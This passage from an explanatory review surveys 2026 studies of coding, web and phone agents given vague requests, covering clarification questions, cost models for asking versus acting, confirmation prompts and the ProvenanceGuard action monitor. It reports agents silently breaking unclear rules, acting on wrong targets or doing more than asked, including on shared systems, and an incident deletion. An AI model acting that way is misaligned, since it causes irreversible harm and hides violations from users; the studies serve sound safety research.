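On average, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0 points, so the user would typically see a finished task with no sign that the model had broken a rule.

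The 73-point drop partly reflects how the researchers defined compliance. In the version with missing constraints, they still checked the agents against rules that nobody had given them, and some of the tools gave access to restricted material. The ambiguous version is a fairer test of how agents read a rule, and compliance still fell to 46.6%. In one scheduling task, for example, the ambiguous version prohibited material that was clearly secret but described the tools for reading profiles as resources for the submission.

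Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, which accounts for some of the unfinished work. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues calculated

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

for each run. Here $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and $F$ is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The formula thus assumes that any question would have brought the agent all the missing information.

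Even on that generous assumption, questions would have done little to prevent broken rules. When constraints were unclear, estimated compliance reached only 30.1%, because agents rarely asked. A user who cares about a rule therefore has to state it plainly.

### Acting on the wrong target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance work on software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. The study kept the system the same and varied the instruction in three ways: how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether it placed the work on an isolated system or a shared one. This produced 2,208 instructions. The agents could act without approval, and a program compared the system before and after each run.

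Agents changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. The table gives percentages of all runs, including those in which the agent didn't act.

| Harness and model | Correct action only | Wrong target or excessive action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
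| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek-v4 almost always acted, so it took more correct actions than any other model, but also more harmful ones. It would have ranked first on a test scored only by completed tasks.

The wording of the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of actions were correct. With the vaguest references, which could fit several objects ("the old one"), only 8.6% were correct and 75.1% affected a wrong target. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is vague, an agent can see the candidates and so has something specific to ask about. As the purpose became vaguer, Haiku in Claude Code at first asked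 more often, in up to 63.1% of runs, but it asked in only 49.6% at the vaguest level.

The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on isolated systems and 64.0% on shared ones, where a mistake can affect other people and may be impossible to undo.

Most of the models in this study were small, and larger or newer models may be more careful. Each task also had only one approved action, so the program may have counted some defensible alternatives as mistakes. But the comparison between isolated and shared systems doesn't depend on that, because both used the same tasks and approved actions.

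### Asking when solutions disagree

Since models often fail to notice a gap in a request, researchers have looked for signs of it in the models' outputs. ClarifyGPT, a method from 2024, has a model write several programs for the same request and runs them on the same inputs. If the programs behave differently, the model asks the user about the difference. TiCoder instead shows the user a test, made up of an input and an output, and asks whether that is the behaviour they want. A user who can't say precisely what a program should do may still recognize a wrong result.

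Comparing a model's samples can reveal a misreading only if the samples disagree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examined a request for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the tests for the task required the largest whole number. Because all the programs behaved alike, ClarifyGPT's method would not have produced a question.

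To find out how common this is, the researchers gave three models programming tasks from a benchmark called MBPP, rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs for each task. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and type of rewriting, all ten behaved identically on the benchmark's test inputs, so the method gave no warning. Some of this agreement was harmless because the programs were correct. But on 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten programs shared the same wrong behaviour.

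Taking more samples raises the chance of seeing a rare reading only slowly, and it won't reveal the right reading if the model never adopts it. If a model adopts another reading 10% of the time, ten samples have a 35% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a reading the model adopts 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over \$391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about \$13 for ten samples each.

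The researchers also repeated ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1 Mini and a simulated user who knew the right program. On the ambiguous tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and eventually to 51.3%, compared with about 76% with the original descriptions. The questions concerned only the differences between the sampled programs, so if two wrong programs handled an unusual input differently, the user's answer resolved that difference but did not correct the error they shared. By the end of the conversations, the model had settled on a wrong program for 48.7% of the tasks, up from 23.0% before any questions.

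When the automatic repair of ambiguous descriptions relies only on disagreement between samples, it also misses errors that all the samples share. Examples in the description can reveal such errors. A user can get similar protection by checking a concrete case, even when the samples agree. If the model had asked whether the answer for a list containing 3, 4.5 and "apple" should be 4.5, the author could have said no.

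### How much do questions help?

The largest gains come from tasks that an agent can hardly do without asking. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 programming tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which paid at least \$4,000. The opening request for each task left out important requirements. Before writing any code, the agent could ask a simulated client any number of questions, and it was instructed to clarify essential details.

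| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| The request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| All the requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The percentages are the shares of tasks on which the software passed every test. For both models, asking questions closed more than half of the gap in pass rates between incomplete and complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, passed 67% of the tasks after asking. Questions probably help less in ordinary use, because the missing information here included details that good judgement could not have supplied, such as how the tests would start the program and what format they required.

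The study also gives some evidence on whether restating the task can reveal a misreading. In a separate run that began from the same conversation with the client, each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the agent's software met a requirement 86.3% to 91.3% of the time when its answer about that requirement was correct, and 33.9% to 68.4% of the time when the answer was wrong. A wrong restatement is therefore a useful warning, though the software can still fail a requirement that the agent restated correctly. The agents also misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, so having an agent repeat the client's answers back could catch some errors that asking questions alone would not.

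Questions helped much less when agents used websites on a person's behalf. In *PersonaCUABench* by Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), simulated users of various ages and backgrounds put 74 tasks into their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements. Across 3,330 runs, nine models asked only 609 questions, and 24% of those were about a requirement that the user had omitted.

The researchers then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its average completion score on the users' requests did not improve, going from 43.4% to 42.1%. Many of the failures had little to do with missing information. In 59.9% of the runs that scored lower than the same model did with the original request, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got it wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely because of requirements that the user never mentioned.

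Agents that are made to ask more questions also ask more needless ones. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports that adding a clarification phase to agents that operate a phone led them to succeed more often and ask more of the necessary questions, but a larger share of the questions they asked were needless. *CONTRA* (2026) tries to avoid this in programming by searching broadly for possible questions and then filtering out the ones that don't matter. It reports a better balance between missed and needless questions than the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands achieve with the same model.

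The user also has to be able to answer a necessary question, which *Asking What Matters* (2026) treats as a separate problem in its study of 700 incomplete software tasks. The simulated users in the Upwork, website and MBPP experiments had access to the intended task. A manager who hasn't decided what they want can't answer as those users could, and might learn more from seeing a draft.

### Is it better to ask or to act on an assumption?

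The answer depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an assumption is wrong with probability $p$. If it is wrong, the user notices in time with probability $d$ and has to spend $U$ on undoing and redoing the work. Otherwise the mistake does harm $H$. If a question costs $c$ and the answer would settle the matter, asking is cheaper when

$$c < p\,\big[\,d\,U + (1-d)\,H\,\big]$$

Suppose the shop owner would need three minutes to answer a question about the list. The model's assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the owner would certainly notice a wrong list and could replace it in five minutes. Going ahead would waste one minute on average, so the model should make the list and state its assumption. Now suppose an agent has only a 0.1% chance of deleting the wrong database, but recovering would take 100 hours. Going ahead would waste six minutes on average, so the agent should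 ask the three-minute question first.

Stating the assumption raises $d$, the chance that the user notices the misreading in time, but only if the user reads it, so it belongs at the top of a report. When the action can't be undone, noticing the misreading afterwards helps little, so the agent has to ask before it acts.

Developers can't rely on an agent to make this calculation by itself. Agreement between samples doesn't show that $p$ is small, and the agents in the maintenance tests acted almost as often on shared systems as on isolated ones, although $H$ was larger for the shared ones. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes comparing agents that always ask, never ask, ask when their confidence is low, or ask when the risk is high. It reports no results, but the evidence so far favours a rule based on risk. A developer can list the actions that are hard to reverse, such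 as deleting data, paying money and sending messages, and set the harness to require confirmation for each. At PocketOS, such a rule would have stopped the deletion no matter how confident the agent was that it would affect only the staging environment.

Confirmation becomes less effective if people have to give it constantly. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may well have been fine, but someone who approves nearly everything could easily approve a wrong deletion. Reserving confirmation for serious actions and naming the exact target in the question both help.

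An agent can often do the reversible part of a task and stop before the rest. In one of the website tasks, an older user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so the automatic check recorded a failure, but the simulated user gave the agent the top rating. In 11.2% of the runs that scored lower than the original request, the agent had stopped as the user asked.

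A separate program can also look for unjustified assumptions before an action runs. ProvenanceGuard uses a language model to check whether the user's request and the earlier steps support the agent's choice of tool, the details it fills in, and its interpretation of the request. It should therefore block a payment if the user said only to "handle" the request. On one benchmark, it misjudged 2.1% of runs with a misaligned action, compared with 44.3% when a language model judged only whether the action was acceptable. On a second benchmark, of workplace tasks, the rates were 18.7% and 32.4% respectively, and ProvenanceGuard also interrupted 13.0% of the runs that had completed their task correctly.
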